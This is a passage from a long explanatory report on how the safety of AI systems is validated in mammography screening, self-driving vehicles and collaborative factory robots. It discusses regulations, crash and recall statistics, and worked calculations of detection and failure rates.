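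Setting a separate threshold for each machine raised the AI's sensitivity on Philips images to 77.1 percent and cut the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6 to 12.7 percent. An executive at the AI's maker told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the lower sensitivity on Philips images. Those images included only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity on them at the shared threshold could have been from 48 to 81 percent. The study also treated the AI as if it made decisions alone, but the product is meant to assist a radiologist.

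Even after averaging many studies, it is uncertain how well AI will perform in a new setting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, gives a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for AI working alone, but estimates that the AUC in a new setting could range from 0.73 to 0.96.

A trial takes years, and makers release new versions of their software much faster than trials can test them. MASAI's last participants joined in December 2022. A maker could run a new version on the trial's stored mammograms to check that it finds the same cancers, which is far cheaper than another trial. However, this would not show how radiologists respond if the new version marks different areas or raises more false alarms.

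### What regulators and standards require

Regulators usually require much less than a randomised trial to authorise a device. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the "De Novo" route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which normally involves clinical studies.

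*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) notes that 510(k) does not require prospective testing on people. A maker can compare its software with an older product on stored scans. This may show that the two are about equally accurate on those scans, but not that either helps patients in a particular hospital.

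In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs a certificate from a notified body before the maker can apply the CE mark and sell it. The maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published research, data from an equivalent device or the maker's own studies. The maker must specify and justify how much clinical evidence is enough, and the notified body reviews that reasoning. After release, the maker must keep collecting clinical data. The system in the Swiss study had a CE mark.

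Two standards support much of this work. Under ISO 14971, which covers risk management, the maker lists hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, compares each risk with limits it has set, and reduces any risk that exceeds them. It then judges the remaining risk and watches for new problems after release. The EU has cited the European edition as a harmonised standard, and the FDA also recognises ISO 14971. ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 gives guidance on applying the same process to machine learning, where hazards include unrepresentative training data and users who trust the output too much.

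IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle, including planning, requirements, testing, version control and bug fixes. Its 2015 version sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause (no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death) and requires more work for the higher classes.

IEC 62304, like ISO 26262 for cars, would not catch the pneumonia networks' shortcut, because the code contains no bug. ISO 14971 offers more protection, but only if somebody lists "the network relies on hospital markings" as a hazard and chooses external validation to control it. Neither standard sets a minimum sensitivity or specifies how many hospitals the validation must cover.

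### How makers test authorised devices

Public records suggest that many makers do little more than the rules require. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2020. The public summaries for 126 of them described only retrospective studies, and 93 had no publicly reported test at more than one site.

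A later count found evidence that was not much better. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices and found clinical performance studies in the summaries of 505. They identified 41 of those studies as prospective and 12 as randomised. Makers may have run other studies that they didn't report publicly, but hospitals can't use those as evidence.

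Lee and colleagues compared the clinical validation reported for AI devices with the devices' recall records. Of 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024, 60 had been recalled, 182 times in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls. About 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

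This does not prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways, and some recalls concerned physical faults that a test of the AI would not detect. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Recalls are also a poor measure of diagnostic failure, because doctors may never notice a few extra missed tumours.

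### Should every hospital run its own test?

Wong and colleagues want hospitals to test the sepsis model on their own patients, and the mammography results also support local testing. National authorisation could not have shown that the London services' threshold was out of date, or that one of the Swiss programme's machines was a poor match for the software. The argument for local validation is that such failures depend on the site, so only data from the site can reveal them.

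The main practical objection is that this takes a lot of data. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a service that screens 20,000 women a year would find 160, so it could check its overall sensitivity in about a year. Checking sensitivity for an ethnic group that makes up 5 percent of those women would take almost 20 years. Interval cancers add further delay because they take years to appear.

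Many hospitals also lack staff who can test AI locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 61 percent of hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44 percent had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to run these checks. Poorer hospitals might have to go without useful software if regulators required full local validation, but if it stays voluntary, they may use software that nobody has tested on patients like theirs.

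Comparing the software's recall rate with a human reader's is much easier than some other checks, because it doesn't require knowing which women have cancer. At the first London service, the software would have recalled about 150 of the first 1,358 women, compared with about 50 for the human reader, which was enough to show that something was wrong. Almost any hospital could do a silent run of this kind with help from the maker, although a normal recall rate would not show that the software was finding the right women.

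Regional programmes could do the slower work by pooling cancer cases from every hospital that uses the same make of scanner. Even then, a good test may reveal a problem that the hospital cannot fix. A new threshold was not enough on the Philips machine, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some programmes may have to stop using AI on certain machines.

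## What has been shown for self-driving vehicles?

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first international rules for vehicles that drive themselves, in two documents with much the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTRs as templates that each country can choose whether to turn into national law.

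Regulation 185 was still not in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected its entry into force to take about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

### What the rules require

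Both documents cover automated driving systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain (ODD), whether or not a person has to be ready to take over. A manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system, which auditors check, from development through to use on the road
- show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible
- submit a safety case
- monitor its vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities
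- fit each vehicle with a recorder for safety data.

The vehicle has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but neither document quantifies that standard. The draft of GTR 26 stated that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that it set no quantitative performance requirements. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

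This choice makes sense because a maker could tune its software to pass a fixed test. If the test had a dummy pedestrian step out in front of a car on a dry track, passing it would reveal little about how the car would respond to a cyclist in the rain. A safety case can cover both situations. But two authorities can disagree about the same safety case, and because countries recognise one another's decisions, a lenient authority's approval could also allow the car on the road in stricter countries. The drafters have written guidance to get authorities to apply the rules in the same way, and it went to the forum's November session.

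In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules as the start of a regulatory framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

### Objections from Britain and Japan

Governments were already finding problems when the working group on automated driving met in Sydney in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, has summaries of their papers.

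Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. If the regulation required a car to give way to ambulances but did not say how to assess this, one authority might insist on a track test and another might accept a paragraph in the safety case. Britain asked whether the group should align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it, remove it or leave it as it is.

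Japan raised the question of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer. Such systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. But it is hard to see how they reach a decision, reproduce what they did, or find the root cause of an accident.

End-to-end models are awkward for a rule built on safety cases. The usual safety case divides the driving task into steps, so that engineers can show separately that the car detects a pedestrian at 40 metres, predicts where she will walk and brakes in time. An end-to-end model may have no separate detection step to test. A proposal from the engineering association SAE, *ADS* (2026), would require a root cause analysis of any collision involving the system during approval testing. If the system had helped to cause the collision, the maker would have to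 show that it had dealt with the causes. The maker of an end-to-end system might struggle to offer more than a plausible guess about what those causes were.

Japan wants the group to identify the issues first, then consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. Final drafts of any changes may not be ready until January 2029, the deadline in the plan for amending both documents.

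### Self-certification in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which the law requires to be specific and objective. A rule that depends on whether a safety case is convincing doesn't fit that system well, and Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy GTR 26 into its regulations. The country has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, although states have their own rules.

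The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, acts mostly after something has gone wrong. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It can also investigate defects, and manufacturers file recalls with it. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, road works and dealing with the emergency services, but it is taking comments until July 2027.

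An American company can therefore put driverless cars on the road without a federal examiner accepting its safety case. Waymo has a safety case and says it uses it to decide whether each version of its system is safe enough to release. But the strongest public evidence about its cars comes from what happened after release.

### 271 million miles

Waymo runs a taxi service with no one in the driver's seat. In June 2026, its *From the road* (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. By the end of June, the total was 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and the reduction was 95 percent.

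Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the counts in this table follow.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| With any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault, so Waymo can't improve its figures by blaming someone else.

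Three crashes is a small number, but it is too far below 58 for chance to be a plausible explanation. If the human figure is right, the 95 percent confidence interval for Waymo's reduction is about 85 to 99 percent. The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. Cars no safer than those drivers would have a 15 percent chance of avoiding any serious crashes over that distance.

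The reduction also varies with the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, about half the expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's total.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too few miles to make a comparison. It then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, since dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so using a single national figure would make the cars look better than they should in Phoenix and worse than they should in San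 Francisco.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet operator counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the rate per driver, one crash per 100 miles.

Many crashes are never reported to the police. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human crash rate on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. Without this adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no such adjustment.

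Other weaknesses are harder to put a number on:

- Crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. More night driving than average would make Waymo's cars look worse than they are, and less would make them look better.
- Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report does, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report. If three such crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 percent.
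- The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, as police data do. If a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo car and hit a lorry, the crash would not appear.
- The total combines every version of the software since the service began, so it describes no single version. Nearly a fifth of the miles come from the latest three months.

Waymo has reasonable answers to two other objections. The first is that its cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by the same 82 percent. The second is that its cars are newer than most. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, however, they had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

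The choice of human drivers is a bigger issue. Waymo's benchmark is the average driver, but Regulation 185 calls for a comparison with a competent and careful one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a similar test, and nobody has a crash rate for such drivers. To match Waymo's record, they would need less than a fifth of the average driver's rate of injury crashes. Waymo's cars may well meet the stricter test on the streets they have driven, but these data can't prove it.

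### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. It reported that Waymo's cars, over about 50 million driverless miles, had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

The researchers first had to make the two sets of data comparable. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people often don't report real crashes. So the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes. Of the remaining 736, they kept the 22 percent that they judged an ordinary person would have called the police about. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, compared with about 200 for human drivers over the same distance.

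| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The Austin figure is based on little driving. The San Francisco figure is more notable because Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The IIHS and Waymo figures measure different things over different periods, and IIHS notes that a light bump can break an expensive sensor, which can push a driverless car's crash over the reporting threshold. A fleet could therefore have many costly minor crashes but few injuries. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81 percent fewer across the four cities, which nearly matches Waymo's own overall figure.

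IIHS chose its own method but relied on the companies' crash reports and on Waymo's mileage. The agreement between its result and Waymo's is good evidence that the result does not depend on how Waymo defines a crash, but weaker evidence that the underlying records are complete.

### Why deaths don't settle the question

Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes them, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths alone.

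A rough calculation supports this. At the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 3.3 deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles of human driving. If the self-driving cars had no deaths over that distance, the record would be just enough for 95 percent confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. This is in line with RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which used an older death rate. A record with one death would fall short, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 16 percent chance of one death or fewer. The chance of three or fewer would be 59 percent. The national rate is also a poor match for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads.

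If the cars are as safe as the injury figures suggest, it may not take very long to show that they have a lower death rate than human drivers. If their true death rate is 80 percent below the human rate, there is an 87 percent chance that they would have two or fewer deaths in 525 million miles, few enough to show that they are safer. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, so it could cover the remaining distance in little more than a year. The data would still come from a mixture of old and new software.

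Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but it can't reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

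NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. With both in place, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and should move, a dangerous mistake that the older feature had not caused before.

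The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Police had issued 12 citations. Waymo stressed that no collisions had occurred and that the sensors for detecting people had kept working as the cars passed the buses.

The problem continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who helps the cars with confusing situations, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered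 "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

The new software did stop the car in this case, but a human gave the wrong answer. A test of the software alone would have missed that error, so the safety case also has to cover the remote staff, including what they can see on their screens and how quickly they have to reply.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether a Waymo recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was crossing the road, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six. NHTSA has not yet determined why the incidents after the fix happened.

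This case bears on how regulators should treat updates. Waymo had driven a very long way before August 2025 without this behaviour, and no one could have predicted it from those miles. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that carmakers run an AI management system, with procedures for data, testing and changes, partly to avoid new approval each time a model changes. Requiring approval for every update would delay urgent fixes, including the fix for this behaviour. But under the Dutch proposal, the carmaker would usually decide whether an update like Waymo's was safe.

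### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May because its cars might slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads.

Unlike the school bus problem, this one did not come from a recent update, since the recall covers systems going back to March 2022. ISO 21448 addresses this sort of danger, in which no part has broken. The sensors detected the water, but the system made a poor decision about it.

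Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) in this way is quick and doesn't require the software to learn to judge water depth, but someone has to predict which roads will flood.

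### What a good average leaves out

Failures like these barely change an average crash rate. Suppose that passing a stopped school bus leads to a serious injury once in 10,000 times. A fleet could do it 100 times and add an expected 0.01 serious crashes to a record in which human drivers would have had 58. The cars could pass stopped school buses every week, breaking a law that protects children, and still keep their 95 percent advantage over human drivers.

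Measuring how the cars behave around school buses requires a count of their encounters. Showing that a car stops correctly at least 99.9 percent of the time would take about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, all with the same software. Waymo's recall report does not give the number of encounters. It says the company's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but does not give that rate. Without both figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether 25 recorded violations in two cities is better or worse than human drivers would do.

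The average still holds despite the violations. Someone crossing a street in Phoenix is safer if the approaching car is a Waymo than if it has an average local driver, and that would be true even if Waymo's cars handled school buses badly. A regulator can accept the overall record and still demand separate evidence for particular situations, or keep the cars out of those situations until it gets some.

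The average also applies only to the kind of driving it was calculated from. It includes no freeway miles, so it can't show how the cars handle a freeway lane closed for road works. None of the five areas gets much snow, yet in July 2026 Waymo was preparing to start driverless operation in Denver, and it also plans to expand to London and Munich. The Atlanta results are encouraging because the cars did well in a city with its own road layout and traffic. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thought the consistency between cities strengthened Waymo's conclusions. But the Atlanta results are weak evidence of how the cars will handle blizzards in Denver or driving on the left in London.

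### Other companies

Waymo's results don't apply to its competitors' cars, which use different software and sensors. IIHS counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all the other companies combined. It could not calculate crash rates for any of them because US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles.

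Whether ten crashes is a good or bad record depends on how many miles a company's cars have driven. In the IIHS study, human drivers had about four such crashes per million miles. Ten crashes in 10 million miles would be 75 percent below that rate, while ten in one million miles would be two and a half times the human rate. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Requiring every operator to report its mileage, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately, would be a cheap way to start fixing this.

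## What has been shown for collaborative robots?

Unlike the new rules for self-driving cars, standards for factory robots set numerical limits on how hard a robot may hit someone, how close it may get to a person before it stops, and how often a protective device may fail. Engineers developed these limits for devices such as laser scanners, which react to any object in their way. The limits are much harder to apply to a neural network, because it has to recognise a person before it can react.

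The main standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the parts it handles and the safeguards around it. The revision includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification on robots that work near people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in 2011. Part 1 does not apply to medical, service or consumer robots, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025).

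The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", as IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment, points out. It does so because the danger depends on the whole job. For example, an arm that is harmless when it hands someone a foam block could kill when it holds a knife.

### Allowing contact

In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but the force and pressure of the contact must stay within limits for each part of the body. Engineers can measure both before anyone uses the robot. This protection doesn't depend on detecting people, so it can't fail because a neural network missed someone.

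*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used energy limits to check a two-armed robot that solders cables onto electric motors. The limits were 1.6 joules for the chest, 0.49 for a hand and 0.11 for the face. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter. An arm with an effective moving mass of 4 kg would reach the hand limit at about 0.5 m/s and the face limit at about 0.23 m/s.

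At the reduced speed it used near people, the soldering robot had at most 0.295 joules of energy. That is safe for hands by this measure but almost three times the limit for the face. The researchers considered contact with the face unlikely because the robot worked between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, below head height, but a worker bending down to pick up a dropped cable could bring their face into that range. Slowing the robot from 70 to about 43 percent of its normal speed would have met the face limit too.

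These limits also assume blunt contact with a body part that can move away. They don't cover a hand trapped against the table, or contact with the hot soldering iron that one arm of this robot carries.

### Keeping a distance

Robots that are too fast, heavy or sharp for safe contact need another method. In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor tracks how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The distance it needs is

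S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + b + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's, t_r is the time the system takes to react, and t_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. The braking distance is b, which is half of v_r × t_s if the robot slows down at a constant rate. C is an allowance for measurement errors and for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds.

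Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the usual design figure, while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and the allowances total 0.2 metres.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 metres before it starts to brake.
- It covers another 0.15 metres while braking.
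- With the allowances, the total is 1.35 metres.

If an AI system needs another 0.2 seconds to process each image, the person and the robot get a further (1.6 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.52 metres closer. The required distance rises from 1.35 to 1.87 metres, and a circle of that radius takes up almost twice as much factory floor. To keep the distance at 1.35 metres, the robot would have to slow to about 0.53 m/s.

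Some AI systems are faster than this. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that took about 0.066 seconds on a powerful graphics card, which would add only 0.17 metres.

But the formula assumes that the system detects the person, and no distance is large enough if it never does. If a worker steps out from behind a pallet and the network recognises her a second late, she and the robot can get 2.6 metres closer in that time.

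### How often may the protection fail?

ISO 13849 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. Each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures, such as a stop signal that never reaches the motors.

| Performance level | Fewer than one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 hours |
| c | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 1 million hours |
| e | 10 million hours |

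PL d is the common target for collaborative applications, according to Thumm and colleagues. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 usually requires only PL b for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, according to the machinery safety firm IBF Solutions.

Engineers calculate the failure rate from data on the components and their self-checks, as for the relay described earlier. They also assess whether one fault could disable both the main channel and its backup. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), who work for Siemens, give an example of the failure rate calculation in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. An emergency stop button and its monitoring have 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the controller and its modules have 5. The combined rate is about one dangerous failure per 170 million hours, which is well within PL e before counting the switches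 that cut the power.

The rate alone doesn't earn a performance level. ISO 13849 also requires a suitable control architecture and measures against software faults and design mistakes.

### A missed worker is not a broken part

Suppose a camera and a neural network replace the button. The combined failure rate of the lens, processor and wiring might be similarly low, but it would not include the times when every part works and the network misses someone. The network might miss a worker who is crouching because its training images mostly showed people standing, or one whose body is hidden by a trolley except for her shoulder.

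Such misses can outnumber component failures. If workers approach the robot ten times an hour and the network misses one approach in 10,000, it will miss one every 1,000 hours on average. Even if only one miss in 100 were dangerous, there would be a dangerous miss every 100,000 hours, which is ten times the limit for PL d. If every miss were dangerous, the network could miss no more than one approach in ten million to stay within that limit.

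IEC TS 62998, a technical specification on sensors that protect people, comes closer to this problem. It covers sensors and combinations of sensors that have no product standard. It addresses both whether a sensor's parts work and whether the sensor can detect people in its surroundings, including the effects of light, dust or rain. For a camera network, somebody would still have to find out how often workers crouch or stand half hidden, and collect enough examples to test the network.

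### Letting a conventional sensor overrule the AI

Usually, as described earlier, an AI system may plan the robot's movements, but a certified conventional sensor stops the robot. The sensor can be a laser scanner or a light curtain, which is a row of beams that reacts when something blocks one. It doesn't have to distinguish people from objects, so an unusual posture or coat makes no difference as long as the person breaks a beam. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a factory inspection cell. Software flags low-confidence AI predictions before they become robot commands, and a separate emergency-stop circuit can halt all motion.

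However, the sensor also stops the robot for trolleys and for people who are only walking past. Kim and colleagues estimated how much this slows production by recording the soldering robot while it made ten motors with workers nearby, then replaying the recordings with different safety rules. A conventional rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table increased production time by 23 percent. Their neural network, which slowed the robot in an outer zone and stopped it in an inner one, increased production time by 9 percent. Some of that advantage probably came from having two zones, which a conventional scanner can also have.

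Reducing the protected area doesn't always make the robot more productive, because it must then move more slowly to stop in time. Suppose a large area causes 12 unnecessary stops an hour and the robot loses 15 seconds each time, or 180 seconds in total. With a smaller area, it loses only 60 seconds to four stops, but it also works 10 percent more slowly and so loses another 360 seconds. The total is 420 seconds, so the large area is better. Beside a busy aisle, the large area might cause 40 stops and the small one ten. The losses would then be 600 and 510 seconds, and the small area would be better.

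Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, used AI to propose protective zones without giving it control of the robot. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts in two working factories. Software then replayed their paths to count the stops that each possible zone would have caused. In one cell, it recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal, and the laser scanner still controlled when the robot stopped. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells.

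In this arrangement, if the camera misses people, the recommended area may be inefficient, but it must still satisfy the separation formula. This seems a sensible way to use an imperfect detector. Even so, the researchers could not find a third company willing to take part. Firms worried about data protection and did not want to repeat the risk assessment for a cell that had already passed. The paper cites a survey of German robot integrators in which 75 percent said safety standards limited what collaborative robots could achieve.

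### When stopping is dangerous

A certified sensor protects people only if the robot can stop safely when the sensor triggers. A conventional arm's brakes hold it still when it loses power, but a walking humanoid robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

Ding and colleagues examined this problem with a small humanoid in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side and triggered a command for the robot to stop and stand still. They could use established methods to assess everything up to the point where the stop command left the safety controller. They could not give a failure rate for what came next, because the robot had to keep its balance using software on a computer without a safety rating. They left the robot's own laser sensor for avoiding obstacles out of the safety argument because nobody had established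 how reliably it worked.

### Tests of AI that detects people

Thumm and colleagues made one of the more serious attempts to measure an AI system against ISO 13849. Their software uses camera images to predict where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. It puts a sphere around each predicted position and uses past errors to set the sphere's size, so that the sphere should contain the real joint 99.99 percent of the time. The robot continues only if it can stop without entering the space the person might occupy.

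They calculated the failure rate as

dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × chance that a prediction fails × chance that a failed prediction leads to undetected contact

The system makes 900,000 checks an hour, and about 1.3 percent of predictions failed, meaning at least one joint was outside its sphere. To estimate the last term, the researchers placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times and found four dangerous contacts. Allowing for chance, the last term is at most about 8 in 100 billion. With 99.999 percent confidence, the system therefore has at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just inside the limit for PL d.

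That confidence applies only to the simulated conditions. The test movements came from one person in a laboratory dataset, and the simulation put the person in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If a worker who hands parts to the robot spent ten times as long there, and the risk rose in proportion, the rate would be nearly ten times the limit. The method also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout. The researchers left the case of people entering and leaving for future work, although detection matters most when a worker arrives.

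Thumm and colleagues call their result "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d. The system has only one channel, with no backup hardware. In their trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it, but confirming the calculated rate through such trials would take millions of hours.

Detectors can do far worse in settings they were not trained for. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, ran a widely used detector on video of pedestrians from raised cameras. It found 43 percent of the people in one scene and 26 percent in another. The researchers then placed imaginary robots in the scenes. Using the study's most accurate method of estimating positions and a simple distance rule, the robots failed to stop in 57 and 78 percent of the cases where someone was within half a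 metre. Most of these failures happened because the system had no position for the person.

These were outdoor scenes, and nobody had retrained the detector for views from above. A product designed for a factory should do much better. But a camera mounted over a robot also films people from above, so a buyer should ask whether the maker tested the detector from that angle.

Tests with real robots have been small. In *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla, 2025), one person walked in and out of a camera's view while a robot arm completed six cycles of movement. The robot slowed down when the person was at the side of the picture and stopped when the person was in the middle. The test measured productivity and smooth motion, and one person following a script can't show how often the detector would miss someone. The robot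 also returns to normal speed if the software detects nobody for three seconds, so a crouching worker whom the network has lost would be next to a robot moving at full speed.

The soldering robot had a more realistic test, on a live production line without a fence. It made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes while workers came and went. Even if its safety monitor missed nobody, a run of that length shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that dangerous misses happen less often than about once every 1.7 hours. The monitor's training data are also a reason for caution, because the simulations used moving boxes of random sizes in place of workers and the real recordings had no people in them. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

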